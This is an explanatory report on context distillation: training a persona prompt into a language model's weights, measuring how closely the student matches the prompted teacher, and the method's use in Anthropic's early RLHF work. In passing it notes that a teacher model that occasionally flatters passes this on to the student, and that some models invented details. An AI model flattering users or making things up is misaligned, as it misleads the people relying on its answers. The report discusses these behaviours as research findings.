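# Context distillation: training a persona prompt into a language model's weights

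## Persona prompts and what it means to train one into a model

Context distillation trains a language model to behave without a prompt as it did with one. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, introduced the term and tried the method on a long prompt showing a polite, helpful assistant at work. The method has other names. *Prompt Injection* (Choi, Jo and colleagues, 2022) uses a term that now usually means an unrelated attack on chatbots. *Prompt Baking* (Bhargava, Witkowski and colleagues, 2024) calls it baking a prompt into a model, and *Prompt Distillation*, from the documentation of Thinking Machines' commercial training service, calls it prompt distillation.

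Developers can distil any prompt, including one that explains how to sort texts by language. A persona prompt is text placed before a conversation to describe or demonstrate the character, values or rules the model should follow. One public example is Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1 시스템 프롬프트* (2026), which runs to thousands of words and opens every conversation with that model in the company's chat apps. Besides product facts and safety rules, it contains instructions to keep a warm tone, be willing to push back, and avoid cursing unless the user asks for it or curses a lot. Researchers often write persona prompts in the first person. For *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote lists of 8 to 13 traits, which they call constitutions, with lines such as "I am risk-averse with respect to the resources under my control".

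### Probabilities, prompts and weights

Given some text, a language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. Software picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again, repeating until the answer is complete. The model computes the probabilities using billions of numbers called weights, which stay fixed while people use it.

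A persona prompt changes a model's input without changing its weights. If the input begins with a description of a blunt librarian, blunt continuations become more probable at every later step. Developers usually supply the description as a system prompt, a block of text placed before the user's first message. The effect lasts for one conversation, and the prompt has to be supplied again for the next one because the weights are unchanged.

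In fine-tuning, the developer collects example texts, and an optimisation algorithm gradually adjusts the model's weights to make those texts more probable. The change affects every later conversation. Because adjusting billions of weights takes a lot of computing resources, many persona experiments train a LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter instead. The original weights stay frozen, and training produces a small correction that is added to them. For a 4,096 by 4,096 weight matrix, which holds about 16.8 million numbers, a rank-16 adapter consists of two thin matrices with 131,072 numbers in total, and their product is the correction. Switching off the adapter restores the original model.

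### The recipe

*Learning by Distilling Context* (Snell, Klein and Zhong, 2022) describes the general method. A teacher model receives the persona prompt and produces the behaviour to be copied. A student model, which starts with the same weights, is trained to reproduce that behaviour without receiving the prompt. The developer provides a source of questions, a teacher template that combines each question with the prompt, a student template that omits the prompt, and, optionally, an answer extractor that keeps only part of the teacher's output.

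In an invented example, the persona prompt is "You are Marlow, a librarian. You speak plainly, you never flatter, and you say so when you do not know." The source of questions produces "I have finished a novel of 300,000 words. Will a publisher take it?" Without the prompt, the model might well begin by congratulating the writer. The teacher template puts Marlow's description before the question, and the teacher answers, "At that length, probably not. Most publishers want a first novel at about a third of that. I don't know your genre, and it matters." The student template contains only the question, without Marlow's description. The teacher's answer is kept whole because there is nothing to extract. The resulting training pair has the bare question as input and Marlow's answer as the output to learn.

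One pair would mostly teach the student about long novels, so the developer repeats the procedure over thousands of questions whose answers share a manner but not a subject. Snell and colleagues used 4,096 examples in most of their experiments. The questions are easy to collect because nobody has to write the answers. They can come from a pool of unlabelled text, a rule-based generator, or a language model.

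The extractor matters when the teacher writes out its reasoning before answering. In one experiment by Snell and colleagues, a small model used a scratchpad to add numbers of up to eight digits. The extractor kept only the total, and the student's accuracy at giving totals directly rose from 0 to 94.7 percent. With a persona prompt, the extractor could remove a passage in which the teacher works out what Marlow would say.

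The student template can also contain an instruction. In another experiment, the teacher was told to finish a negative film review on a positive note, while the student was told only to finish it. Training moves the difference between the two templates, here the positive ending, into the weights. Persona prompts are usually distilled with the simplest setup, in which the student sees only the question and there is no extraction. Snell and colleagues class the 2021 Anthropic method as this special case.

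The student learns what the prompted model does, which may differ from what the prompt asks for. Snell and colleagues saw this when they distilled prompts that each stated one altered fact. The prompts also made the teacher do worse on related facts that should not have changed. It scored 58 on those facts with a prompt and 80 without one, and the student scored 48. Similarly, if a teacher still flatters occasionally despite Marlow's description, the student will learn some of that flattery.

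### Measuring the gap between teacher and student

The standard measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. It compares two probability distributions over the same options and gives a single number, which is zero when they are identical and grows as the second gives too little probability to things the first considers likely. For two next-token distributions $P$ and $Q$ over a vocabulary $V$:

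$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_{v \in V} P(v)\,\log\frac{P(v)}{Q(v)}$$

This quantity averages the logarithm of the ratio between each token's two probabilities, weighting each token by its probability under $P$.

Suppose, to keep the arithmetic small, that an answer to the novelist can open with only three words. The probabilities below are invented.

| First word of the answer | Teacher, with Marlow's prompt | Student before training | Student after training |
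|---|---|---|---|
| At | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.55 |
| It | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| Congratulations | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.15 |

The divergence is about 0.60 before training and 0.01 after, with the teacher as $P$, the student as $Q$, and natural logarithms. For a question about the boiling point of water, the first two columns would have been nearly the same, and the student would have had almost nothing to learn from it.

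A full training loss repeats this comparison at each position in an answer and averages over many questions. Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, write this loss as a sum over the vocabulary at every token. They use the student as $P$, whereas Askell and colleagues used the teacher. KL divergence is not symmetric (swapping the first two columns of the table turns 0.60 into 0.77), so this choice changes which mistakes the loss penalizes most. A developer can also skip the calculation and fine-tune the student on answers the teacher has written, as Thinking Machines describes. With enough sampled answers, this approximates the same objective with the teacher as $P$.

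### Why not keep the prompt?

A prompt takes minutes to write and anyone can edit it afterwards, so distilling one into the weights needs a justification. The oldest is that it saves computation, because a model given a prompt has to process it on every call along with the user's text. Choi and colleagues measured this on T5, a small language model from Google. With a 512-token prompt attached, one inference took about ten times the computation and nearly twice as long as with the prompt in the weights. Their headline figure, a 280-fold saving, is extrapolated to a prompt of about 14,000 tokens, which did not fit in their GPU's memory. The persona descriptions they tested averaged 60 tokens, and the saving for prompts that short would be far smaller.

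Caching has further weakened the cost argument for distillation. Providers now store the model's intermediate results for a prompt that many calls share, and OpenAI charges a tenth of the normal input price to reuse them on most of its recent models, and a twentieth on several of the newest. OpenAI calculates that ten calls sharing a cached prompt cost 2.15 times the price of processing it once, compared with ten times without the cache. Prompts may also be getting shorter. In The Decoder's *Anthropic says it cut 80 percent of Claude Code's system prompt*, an Anthropic engineer says the company shortened its coding tool's prompt because the newest models do better with fewer instructions and examples. Cost alone is now a weak reason to distil a persona of a few hundred words.

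Even when cached, a prompt takes up space in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. Anthropic's 2021 prompt was 4,600 words long, perhaps 6,000 tokens, and the window held 8,192. Windows are much larger now, and space runs short mainly when a persona includes long example dialogues or a task fills the window with other material.

Another problem is that users can often get a model to reveal its system prompt. *LLM07:2025 System Prompt Leakage*, from the security foundation OWASP, warns developers not to treat the prompt as a secret. Distillation removes the prompt from the conversation, but this is a partial remedy at best. OWASP also expects attackers to work out many of a prompt's rules by watching how the model responds, and a distilled model responds in much the same way.

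A prompt also influences a model less as a conversation grows longer. Bhargava and colleagues cite measurements of this drift in Meta's LLaMA2-70B-chat and propose baking the prompt into the weights to fix it. The researchers who measured the drift suspected that the model pays less and less attention to the opening text. As a workaround in its chat apps, Anthropic can append a reminder to the user's message to help the model keep to its instructions in long conversations.

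The strongest reason to train a persona into the weights, if it is meant to act as a safeguard, may be that prompts can be left out. Dhoot and colleagues point out that a constitution in the system prompt protects nobody once someone removes the prompt. This happens routinely and for innocent reasons. According to Anthropic's *System prompts*, updates to the prompt in its chat apps do not apply to its API, the interface through which other companies build on the model. Any trait the model should have there must come from its weights or the customer's own prompt.

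A drawback of distilling a prompt is that every change to its wording requires a new training run. Bhargava and colleagues report runs as short as five minutes, but a developer would still want to test the new weights before release. Anthropic edits its chat prompt often. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found a long new passage on lyrics in the September version, within days of news that two music publishers were suing the company. Rules of this kind and facts such as today's date are therefore poor candidates for distillation, and a settled character is a better one.

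### Neighbouring methods

Classical distillation trains a small model to imitate a larger one on the same input, so the student learns from the teacher's better weights. In context distillation, the teacher is typically the student's own starting model with a prompt added to its input, and the student learns from the effect of that prompt. Ye and colleagues also allow a larger teacher, in which case the student learns from both differences.

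*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (Mu, Li and Goodman, 2023) describes a model trained once to compress any prompt into the stored activations of a few special "gist" tokens, up to 26 times fewer than the prompt's own tokens. The developer still has to supply those activations on every call, so the method shortens the prompt without removing it.

Activation steering changes a model's internal activations as it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. Lambert's *Crafting Model Character and Products* describes the version for personas, in which researchers average the activations over answers that show a trait, subtract the average over answers that suppress it, and add a multiple of the resulting vector to the activations each time the model produces a token.

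## Conditioning on a prompt versus training on its text

A developer who wants a persona in the weights could fine-tune the model directly on the text of the persona prompt, without a teacher. Askell and colleagues gave two reasons against this in 2021. A prompt is a tiny dataset, so a model trained on it long enough to change its behaviour may overfit and lose other abilities. Even without these problems, training on a text has a different effect from conditioning on it (putting it in the model's input).

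Let $C$ be the prompt and $X$ any text that might follow it. A language model assigns a probability $P(C)$ to the prompt as a piece of writing, and a probability $P(X \mid C)$ to $X$ on the condition that the prompt comes first. Fine-tuning on a prompt of $n$ tokens raises $P(C)$, by maximising

$$\log P(C) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P(c_i \mid c_1, \dots, c_{i-1})$$

This sum does not include $X$, so later conversations change only as a by-product, because the model now treats text resembling the prompt as more common. A model with the prompt in its input samples from $P(X \mid C)$, which is the distribution the developer wanted.

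Askell and colleagues illustrated the difference with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its input gives a very high probability to 64 as the next number. They then fine-tuned models on the list instead. With enough training, these models became very confident at continuing a count once given a few numbers, but they never learned to begin with 64. This is because the first term in the sum above is the probability of "1" with nothing before it, and 64 is not in the list, so the training makes starting at 1 more probable.

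Conditioning behaves more like weighing evidence. Askell and colleagues plotted the model's error at each step of the count alongside Laplace's rule of succession, which says that after $n$ successes in a row, the next attempt has roughly a $1/n$ chance of failing, or about 1.6 percent after 63 numbers. They suggest that with very little data, prompting may not only take less compute than fine-tuning but also work better.

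Training on a prompt's text is an especially poor substitute for conditioning on it when the prompt describes a persona in words. Fine-tuning on "You are Marlow, a librarian" mainly teaches a model to write that sentence, which contains no example of how Marlow answers a novelist. Training on the text works better when the prompt is made of example conversations, as the 2021 prompt was, because the text includes the assistant's replies and the model gets some practice in answering.

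### The prompt

The prompt's full text is public in jareddk's *HHH Prompt used for instilling helpful, honest behavior in language models*, where HHH stands for helpful, honest and harmless. It opens with a short paragraph describing an assistant that is polite, honest and "humble-but-knowledgeable". The fourteen invented conversations that follow make up most of its 4,600 words. Catherine Olsson and Jared Kaplan, two of the paper's authors, wrote the prompt ad hoc, before the team had built any evaluations.

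The topics include salt in pasta water, the abstract of a string theory paper, a friend's parenting and three weeks of tingling in someone's left hand. The assistant often asks what the person means before it answers. When a user asks about a 1996 election in Bangladesh, it recommends looking it up and shares what it vaguely remembers only when pressed. It gives a Yeats poem under a slightly wrong title, then says it may have misremembered.

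The assistant never refuses to help with something dangerous or resists manipulation in any of the conversations. It comes closest to refusing when a user demands to know whether women should be housewives. It declines to give a "right answer" and instead sets out the United Nations' position on women's rights. This made the later results on harmlessness more interesting, because the model had no refusals to copy.

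The 2021 models were pretrained to continue documents and had no training as assistants, so the prompt had to establish both that the text contained an assistant and what that assistant was like. Persona experiments today usually start from a model that already behaves as an assistant, so they distil the difference between one character and another. The 2021 results are therefore a better guide to the method than to what it would achieve on a current model.

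### The training

The loss is the KL divergence between the original model with the prompt and the student without it:

$$L(\theta) = D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(X \mid C) \,\|\, p_\theta(X)\big)$$

Here $p_0$ is the original model and $p_\theta$ is the student, with weights $\theta$. The loss now uses the prompt $C$ only to condition the teacher. It does not reward the student for making the prompt's own text more probable, so the student does not drift towards conversations about pasta.

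In the Marlow example, the teacher wrote answers for the student to learn. Askell and colleagues had the teacher write nothing. They took existing text, half of it general pretraining data and half questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, with the answers labelled as the assistant's turns. In front of each sample they put the prompt and a marker that opens the user's turn. The sample filled what remained of the context window, about 1,500 tokens. They ran the teacher over all of this and recorded its probabilities for the next token at every position. The student then received the sample without the prompt and learned to give the same probabilities at the same positions. For a sample $x_1, \dots, x_T$, the quantity to minimise is

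$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_0(\cdot \mid C, x_{<t}) \,\|\, p_\theta(\cdot \mid x_{<t})\big)$$

where $x_{<t}$ means everything in the sample before position $t$.

This differs slightly from the loss as first written, because a KL divergence between two distributions over whole texts averages over texts that the prompted teacher would write, while the texts here were written by people on the internet. The student learns how the teacher would continue from many points in other people's prose, but few of those points are in the middle of an answer written in the teacher's own style.

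For example, if someone distilled the counting list with this loss, every sample would push the student's first number towards 64, because the teacher predicts 64 there whatever text comes next. But only samples that happen to begin with 64 would directly train the student to follow 64 with 65.

The models had a vocabulary of 65,536 tokens, so storing every token's probability at every position would have taken a lot of space. Askell and colleagues kept the 50 largest log-probabilities at each position and pooled the rest of the vocabulary into a 51st category, which loses little when those 50 tokens hold most of the probability. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) followed the same procedure in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. They distilled on 350 million tokens, less than a thousandth of the 400 billion used in pretraining, with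 a learning rate that started at a twentieth of the pretraining rate and fell to zero.

A prompted model with 52 billion parameters (weights) was the teacher for students of all sizes, down to one with 13 million. Every student except the largest was therefore also learning from a larger model, as in classical distillation, and the smallest had a teacher 4,000 times its size. If a small distilled model did well on a test, the result may be due partly to the larger teacher and only partly to the prompt. Bai and colleagues report that the largest student's loss fell to very low values, and they attribute this to its being distilled from a prompted copy of itself.

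### What the evaluations found

For their main test, Askell and colleagues wrote about 200 questions, each with a better and a worse answer. Around 50 concerned helpfulness, 50 honesty and 50 harmlessness, and the rest were mixed. They counted the model as choosing the answer $a$ with the higher value of $\log[P(a \mid q)/P(a)]$, which measures how much the question $q$ raises the answer's probability and so avoids favouring short answers. The prompt raised accuracy and made it improve faster with model size, and they judged that distillation worked quite well too. Harmlessness scores rose with the others, although the prompt contains no refusals of harmful requests. The models did best on honesty. Askell and colleagues found this ironic, because the same models made things up in conversation, and they thought their honesty questions partly measured general ability.

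TruthfulQA is a set of questions that tend to elicit popular falsehoods from a model, and it was designed so that larger models would do worse. The distilled prompt slightly improved the scores of the largest models. This result corrects an earlier version of the paper, which mistakenly used a non-standard form of the test. A prompt made of TruthfulQA's own examples helped far more than the HHH prompt did, so scores on the test were fairly easy to improve.

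Askell and colleagues had each model complete 1,000 sentence openings, half of them toxic, 25 times each, and used an automatic detector to score the completions for toxicity. Without prompting or distillation, toxicity rose steadily with model size. Both methods lowered it, by similar amounts in the large models. For toxic openings, the reduction grew with model size and became substantial only at about 12 billion parameters.

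These figures probably overstate what the persona achieved. The prompted and distilled models received each opening inside a short dialogue in which the user asks for help finishing the sentence with "something non-toxic", while the plain models received only the opening. Some of the drop in toxicity may therefore come from the request. The comparison between prompting and distillation is more reliable, since both used the same dialogue. The team also had to stop the models from writing the user's next message, because imagined replies such as "Thanks! This looks great!" had lowered the average toxicity by more than the prompt or the distillation did.

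"A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment" also reports tests for an "alignment tax", meaning a loss of performance on other tasks caused by the prompt or the distillation. On Lambada, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, both lowered accuracy slightly at every model size. Changes in the formatting of the passages made a much larger difference. On Python programming problems, where only the prompt was tested, small models did worse with the prompt and the two largest did better.

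Finally, contractors held conversations in which two models answered each message, and they picked the more helpful and honest reply. The table gives the share of comparisons each model won against a model that had the full prompt in its input.

| Model | Opponent, with the full prompt | Share won |
|---|---|---|
| 13B, distilled | 13B | 0.46 |
| 52B, distilled | 52B | 0.46 |
| 13B, with one example conversation | 13B | 0.44 |
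| 52B, with one example conversation | 52B | 0.47 |
| 13B, with the full prompt | 52B | 0.45 |

The contractors slightly preferred the prompted model to the distilled one. Askell and colleagues put the preference at about 53 percent in their text, while the 0.46 in their table implies 54. They call it weak evidence that distillation lost something. The team collected about 6,000 comparisons across 14 pairings of models. An even split would give each pairing about 430 comparisons and each share a standard error of around 2.4 percentage points. One result of 0.46 could easily be chance, though the same result at both sizes makes that less likely.

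A small preference does not necessarily mean that the models differed little. The same contractors barely preferred the 52-billion-parameter model to one a quarter of its size. The authors doubted that the two were equally capable and blamed the contractors' limited training and incentive to finish quickly. The contractors might therefore also have missed real damage from distillation. The results for a single example conversation suggest that they found distilling fourteen conversations about as helpful as including one in the prompt. The test did not include the original model without a prompt, so it cannot show what share of the prompt's benefit survived. Other measures of fidelity are better suited to that question.

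The finding on harmlessness held up less well. For *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) recruited 324 crowdworkers to talk Anthropic's models into bad behaviour and collected almost 39,000 attempts. Models with the HHH prompt, for which the team also trained distilled variants, were not significantly harder to attack than plain ones. Ganguli and colleagues acknowledge that this is inconsistent with the 2021 results, which came from fixed tests. The plain models also had one example conversation in their input, to make them act as a dialogue partner, so the study compared one example conversation with fourteen.

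### A short prompt narrows the gap

Askell and colleagues also compared context distillation with fine-tuning on the HHH prompt itself. Distillation did better on their questions about helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness. But when they put two example conversations before each question, the model fine-tuned on the prompt improved, and the advantage of distillation became much less significant.

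The counting experiment suggests an explanation. A model fine-tuned on the list could count, but only once someone started it off. Similarly, a model fine-tuned on fourteen conversations may have learned how such an assistant talks without learning that the text in front of it is one of those conversations. Two examples are enough to indicate that. If so, part of what distillation added in 2021 was the assumption that an assistant is speaking, and a developer who can include a short prompt at run time would gain less from it. The 2021 paper does not test this explanation, which fits prompts made of example conversations better than written descriptions, since descriptions contain no replies for the model to learn from.

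Later work on ordinary tasks has mostly favoured conditioning first and training on the result. Snell and colleagues gave a teacher model a prompt containing eight examples from SPIDER, a benchmark for turning English questions into database queries. Distilling from this teacher beat fine-tuning on the same examples by 9 percent. In *Self-Distillation for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, Zhu, An and colleagues (2026) put the correct answer to each question in the teacher's input. The student, which sees only the question, learns the teacher's probabilities at each token of that answer. These probabilities leave room for reasonable alternative wordings, which ordinary fine-tuning treats as wrong. Across several tasks on Qwen and Llama models, this method gave higher accuracy on the new task than ordinary fine-tuning and generally did less damage to other abilities.

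*Cartridges* (2025) applies the same kind of loss with a long document as $C$ instead of a persona prompt. The student learns to answer as if the document were in its input, but training adjusts a small stored cache rather than the model's weights.

### A starting point for reinforcement learning

In 2022 Anthropic used the distilled model in its research on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare pairs of a model's answers, and a second model, called a preference model, learns to predict their choices. Reinforcement learning then adjusts the first model to give answers that the preference model scores highly.

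People need an assistant to talk to before the process can begin. A plain pretrained model would have been a poor choice because it was very unlikely to keep to the dialogue format or stop at the end of a turn, which is why Askell and colleagues had left unprompted models out of their contractor tests. Bai and colleagues gave their crowdworkers the distilled 52-billion-parameter model, the only one they had at the start of the project. Some workers asked it for help and chose the more helpful of two answers, while others tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful one. These conversations produced 44,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 42,000 for harmlessness.

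The next stage used rejection sampling. The distilled model wrote several answers to each message, usually 16, and a preference model trained on the first round of data selected the best. This added 52,000 comparisons for helpfulness and 2,000 for harmlessness. Only the last stage included models trained with reinforcement learning, and it added 22,000 comparisons, all for helpfulness. The distilled model wrote the answers in about four-fifths of all the helpfulness comparisons and nearly all the harmlessness ones, so the preference models learned what people like largely from choices between two answers by the HHH persona.

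Reinforcement learning also started from the distilled weights. The reward for an answer was

$$r_{\mathrm{total}} = r_{\mathrm{PM}} - \lambda\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\text{policy} \,\|\, \text{policy}_0)$$

where $r_{\mathrm{PM}}$ is the preference model's score, the policy is the model in training and $\text{policy}_0$ is the distilled model it began as. The second term penalises moving away from the original persona. But Bai and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.001, and they thought a penalty that small might be unnecessary. In practice the persona gave the training somewhere to start and did little to limit where it went.

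Crowdworkers clearly preferred the final RLHF models to the distilled ones. The new preference models chose the better answer 86 percent of the time on the questions Askell and colleagues wrote in 2021, much more often than the distilled models did. OpenAI's InstructGPT, a similar project of the same period, began with supervised training on human demonstrations. Bai and colleagues did not consider their distillation equivalent to that step, calling it "much more like simple prompting".

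By December 2022 Anthropic had dropped context distillation. In *Constitutional AI*, Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) started their RLHF models directly from pretrained ones. They explain that they had seen little benefit from context distillation because reinforcement learning improved the models so much more. Their pretrained models had also improved.

The paper was mainly about training harmlessness without human labels for harm, and the team used a different first stage for this. They gave a helpful assistant a request designed to draw out a harmful answer. After it answered, they told it to criticise its answer using a written principle, drawn at random from a set of 16, and to rewrite the answer accordingly. They repeated the criticism and rewriting for a total of four rounds on each of about 183,000 requests. They then fine-tuned a pretrained model on the requests paired with the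 rewritten answers, mixed with ordinary helpful answers, and began reinforcement learning from the resulting model.

This stage has much in common with context distillation in the broad sense used by Snell and colleagues, because the model that writes the revision has the principle in its input and the model that learns from the revision does not. The fit is loose, since the two models start from different weights and the student copies finished text without seeing any probabilities. Like the earlier distilled model, this stage was meant to let reinforcement learning begin with a model that already gave roughly the right kind of answer. Crowdworkers found the model less harmful after this stage than an assistant trained only to be helpful, and reinforcement learning then made it significantly less harmful again.

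## How closely the trained model matches the prompted one

In 2022 Anthropic needed only a rough copy of its prompted assistant, because reinforcement learning soon changed the model. A developer who wants to release the trained model without the prompt needs a closer match and a way to measure it.

Fidelity is how closely the unprompted student's behaviour matches the prompted teacher's. The teacher receives a persona prompt $C$ and a question $x$, and gives each possible answer $y$ with probability $p_0(y \mid C, x)$. The student receives only the question and gives the same answer with probability $p_\theta(y \mid x)$. Fidelity is perfect over a set of questions if the two probabilities are equal for every answer to every question in the set.

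Fidelity differs from quality. If the teacher sometimes flatters, a student that never does is a better Marlow and a less faithful copy.

There are far too many possible answers to compare the two distributions in full, so researchers measure something narrower. Four different measurements go under the name of fidelity:

- how well the student's next-token probabilities agree with the teacher's
- how much of the prompt's effect on a task score the student recovers
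- how strongly a judge model or classifier finds a trait, such as plain speaking, in each model's answers
- how often a person, or a model standing in for one, can tell which answer came from which model

A student can do well on one of these measures and badly on another. Suppose the teacher opens 5 percent of Marlow's answers with "Frankly", while the student opens 95 percent that way and otherwise writes identically. In an answer of 200 tokens, the KL divergence is about 2.65 at the first token and zero afterwards. The average per token is 0.013, which looks like an excellent match. A judge model rating plain speaking would probably give both models similar scores. But someone who saw one answer from each and guessed that the "Frankly" came from the student would be right 95 percent of the time.

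### The recovery score

Choi and colleagues proposed a score that puts different tasks on one scale. They call it the PI score, after their name for the method, and this report calls it the recovery score:

$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\max(0,\; S_{\text{student}} - S_{\text{baseline}})}{S_{\text{teacher}} - S_{\text{baseline}}}$$

Here $S_{\text{baseline}}$ is the task score of the model with no prompt and no distillation. A recovery score of 0 means the student scores no better than this baseline, and 1 means it scores as well as the prompted teacher. Choi and colleagues use the recovery score only where the prompt helps, since otherwise distillation has no gain to recover.

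An experiment by Snell and colleagues gives a worked example. They took ten tasks from a large collection of language tasks with written instructions. The teacher, an 11-billion-parameter model, saw a description of the task, two good example answers and two bad ones. The student saw only the raw input. The score was Rouge-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. Before distillation the student scored 9.0, since it had no way of knowing what the task was. Afterwards it scored 34.7, and the teacher scored 43.4:

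$$\frac{34.7 - 9.0}{43.4 - 9.0} = \frac{25.7}{34.4} \approx 0.75$$

The student kept about three-quarters of the benefit of the instructions, with inputs about an eleventh as long. The fraction kept varies widely in other experiments.

| Source | What the prompt contained | Baseline | Student | Teacher | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snell and colleagues | Task instructions | 9.0 | 34.7 | 43.4 | 0.75 |
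| Snell and colleagues | Eight examples of database queries | 0.3 | 27.9 | 28.2 | 0.99 |
| Choi and colleagues | Persona description (lower scores are better) | 11.01 | 9.82 | 8.83 | 0.55 |
| Choi and colleagues | Instructions for a pronoun task | 44.0 | 63.3 | 63.6 | 0.98 |
| Choi and colleagues | Instructions for a logical inference task | 64.2 | 64.5 | 67.9 | 0.08 |
| Bhargava and colleagues | One news item | 5 | 55 | 65 | 0.83 |

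The 0.08 is weak evidence of a poor match, because the prompt added only 3.7 points on that task and a small error in any of the three scores would change the result a great deal. Choi and colleagues' other approach, which trained on the text of the prompt, reached 1.08 on the same task. Ye and colleagues distilled system prompts for medical and safety tasks and measured accuracy on 500 test questions, a sample size at which the standard error can exceed two points. If a prompt raised accuracy by five points, a two-point error in the student's score would change the recovery score by 0.4.

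The persona result has other problems. Choi and colleagues used perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts a text, on conversations in which crowdworkers had played the personas. The score therefore measures how well the student predicts what those people wrote, not how well it copies the teacher. They had also fine-tuned the teacher with personas in its input and the student without them, so the two models' weights differed from the start. Taking the logarithm of the perplexities before computing the score would also lower it from 0.55 to 0.52.

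A high recovery score also doesn't measure whether the two models give the same answers. The database student in the table answered 27.9 percent of questions correctly and its teacher 28.2 percent, but they could in principle have been right on entirely different questions.

Snell and colleagues separately tested whether the student gains most from the prompts that help the teacher most. This time the student kept the instructions and examples and lost only the explanations of why each example was good or bad. Across ten tasks, the teacher's gain from the explanations and the student's gain from distillation had a correlation of 0.75 (p = 0.01), which matches the recovery score above only by coincidence.

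This correlation supports the idea that distillation passes on whatever the prompt achieved, but it probably overstates how consistently the student's gains follow the teacher's. Snell and colleagues chose five tasks where explanations helped the teacher most and five where they helped little, and picking extremes tends to raise a correlation. Both gains are also measured from the same baseline score, so an error in that score shifts them in the same direction. Even a perfect correlation wouldn't show that the student matches the teacher, because the student could gain exactly half as much on every task.

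### How close Prompt Baking gets

Bhargava and colleagues trained the student to match the teacher's next-token probabilities, using nearly the same loss function as Askell and colleagues did in 2021. The main difference is that the prompted teacher writes the training text by answering questions, so the student practices predicting tokens partway through the teacher's answers. Bhargava and colleagues trained LoRA adapters and used questions from one general dataset, SQuAD, for all their instruction prompts.

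One of their prompts told the model to always be sad. An automatic tool scored the negative sentiment of the student's answers during training, and the score rose smoothly from the unprompted level to the prompted one. A developer who wants a moderately gloomy model can therefore stop training partway.

As a closer check, the researchers took answers to unseen questions and compared how likely each answer was under the teacher and under the student. The paper's text reports that $r^2$ rose from −16.24 before training to 0.96 after it, but the figure caption reports a rise from 0.69 to 0.98. The paper does not explain the difference. A squared correlation cannot be negative, so the first pair may be a different statistic that also penalizes the student if its likelihoods are all too low.

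Both versions put the trained student close to the teacher. But if the caption is right, a model with no training in sadness already scored 0.69, which makes a correlation of 0.98 less impressive. That baseline may be high because a long answer has a low total likelihood under any model.

On prompts that gave other instructions, the trained models came within 8 percent of the prompted model on held-out questions. On six benchmarks in mathematics, coding and general reasoning, where the prompt contained a few worked examples, they came within 1.4 percent. These gaps are hard to interpret without knowing how much the prompt helped. On one of the mathematics benchmarks, ASDiv, the examples improved accuracy by only 0.2 points, so the original model would have closely matched the prompted one even without distillation.

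The results on news are easier to interpret because the unprompted model knew almost nothing about it. Bhargava and colleagues distilled the news that Pavel Durov, the founder of the messaging service Telegram, had been arrested in France. On 20 questions about it, the original model scored 5 percent, the student 55 percent and the prompted teacher 65 percent, so the student trailed the teacher by two questions. After they distilled a second item about his release, the student reached 77.5 percent and a teacher prompted with both items reached 80 percent.

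They also noticed, in preliminary experiments, that partly trained models sometimes invented related details, and that models were more likely to bring up recently learned news unasked. Similarly, a student trained on a persona might mention its work as a librarian in every other answer and still get full marks on a test of whether it knows its profession.

### Ratings by judge models

Traits such as warmth have no correct answers to count, so researchers usually have a classifier or another language model rate them. When Snell and colleagues distilled the instruction to end film reviews on a positive note, the student's average sentiment score rose from 0.24 to 0.96, slightly above the teacher's score of about 0.94. With a second prompt, labelled neutral in their table, the same method on the same kind of text raised the student's score from 0.24 to only 0.34, a third of the way to the teacher's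 0.54. The student's text was also more varied than the teacher's with both prompts, a difference the sentiment scores do not measure.

An average rating can also hide swings within an answer. *Spotting Out-of-Character Behavior* (Shin, Oh and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two essays from a model told to be neither extroverted nor introverted. One describes a quiet, ordinary day, while the other switches between delight in company and a wish to be left alone, but both are neutral on average. Shin and colleagues therefore had GPT-4o rate every sentence from 1 to 5. From these ratings they calculated the share of sentences in character, the spread of ratings within an answer, and how much the ratings change when the model answers the same prompt again.

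The share of sentences in character correlated at 0.91 with the older method of rating whole answers, so rating each sentence adds little to the measurement of that share. The variation between sentences within an answer correlated at only 0.40 with whole-answer ratings, so those ratings mostly miss it. Shin and colleagues studied prompted models, but rating each sentence would also suit distillation well, because a student that is blunt in half its sentences and gushing in the rest is a poor copy of an evenly polite teacher, even if their averages match.

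Judge models are also less reliable than their wide use suggests. In *Do LLMs Understand Personality?*, Li, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave judges groups of three cases, in which one reply fitted a personality description and two were near misses involving a different trait. Scoring each case out of five, GPT-5.4 ranked the right one above both others in 44.6 percent of groups, compared with 33 percent expected from random ranking. It got 97 percent right on easier pairs, where the alternative reflected the opposite trait. Switching from a five-point to a seven-point scale also changed the judges' accuracy.

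Li and colleagues propose asking about three aspects of a reply separately: its purpose, how it treats the other person and its wording. Their method, PRISM, averages the probabilities that the judge gives to the "in character" label on each aspect. With PRISM, a small Qwen model got 68.2 percent of the hard groups right. Part of this advantage arises because ties, which are common with marks out of five but very rare with probabilities, count as failures. PRISM still improves the results when a tie counts as half right, but by much less than the first comparison suggests. On that measure, the Qwen model scored 80.9 with PRISM and 71.7 without it, and GPT-5.4 scored about 79.

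A judge who overrates fluent answers may give high marks to both teacher and student, making the gap between them look smaller than it is.

### Telling the two models apart

An identification test does not require anyone to decide in advance which traits matter. It also differs from the 2021 comparison in which Anthropic's contractors chose the better of two replies, because someone can find two replies equally good and still tell which model wrote each.

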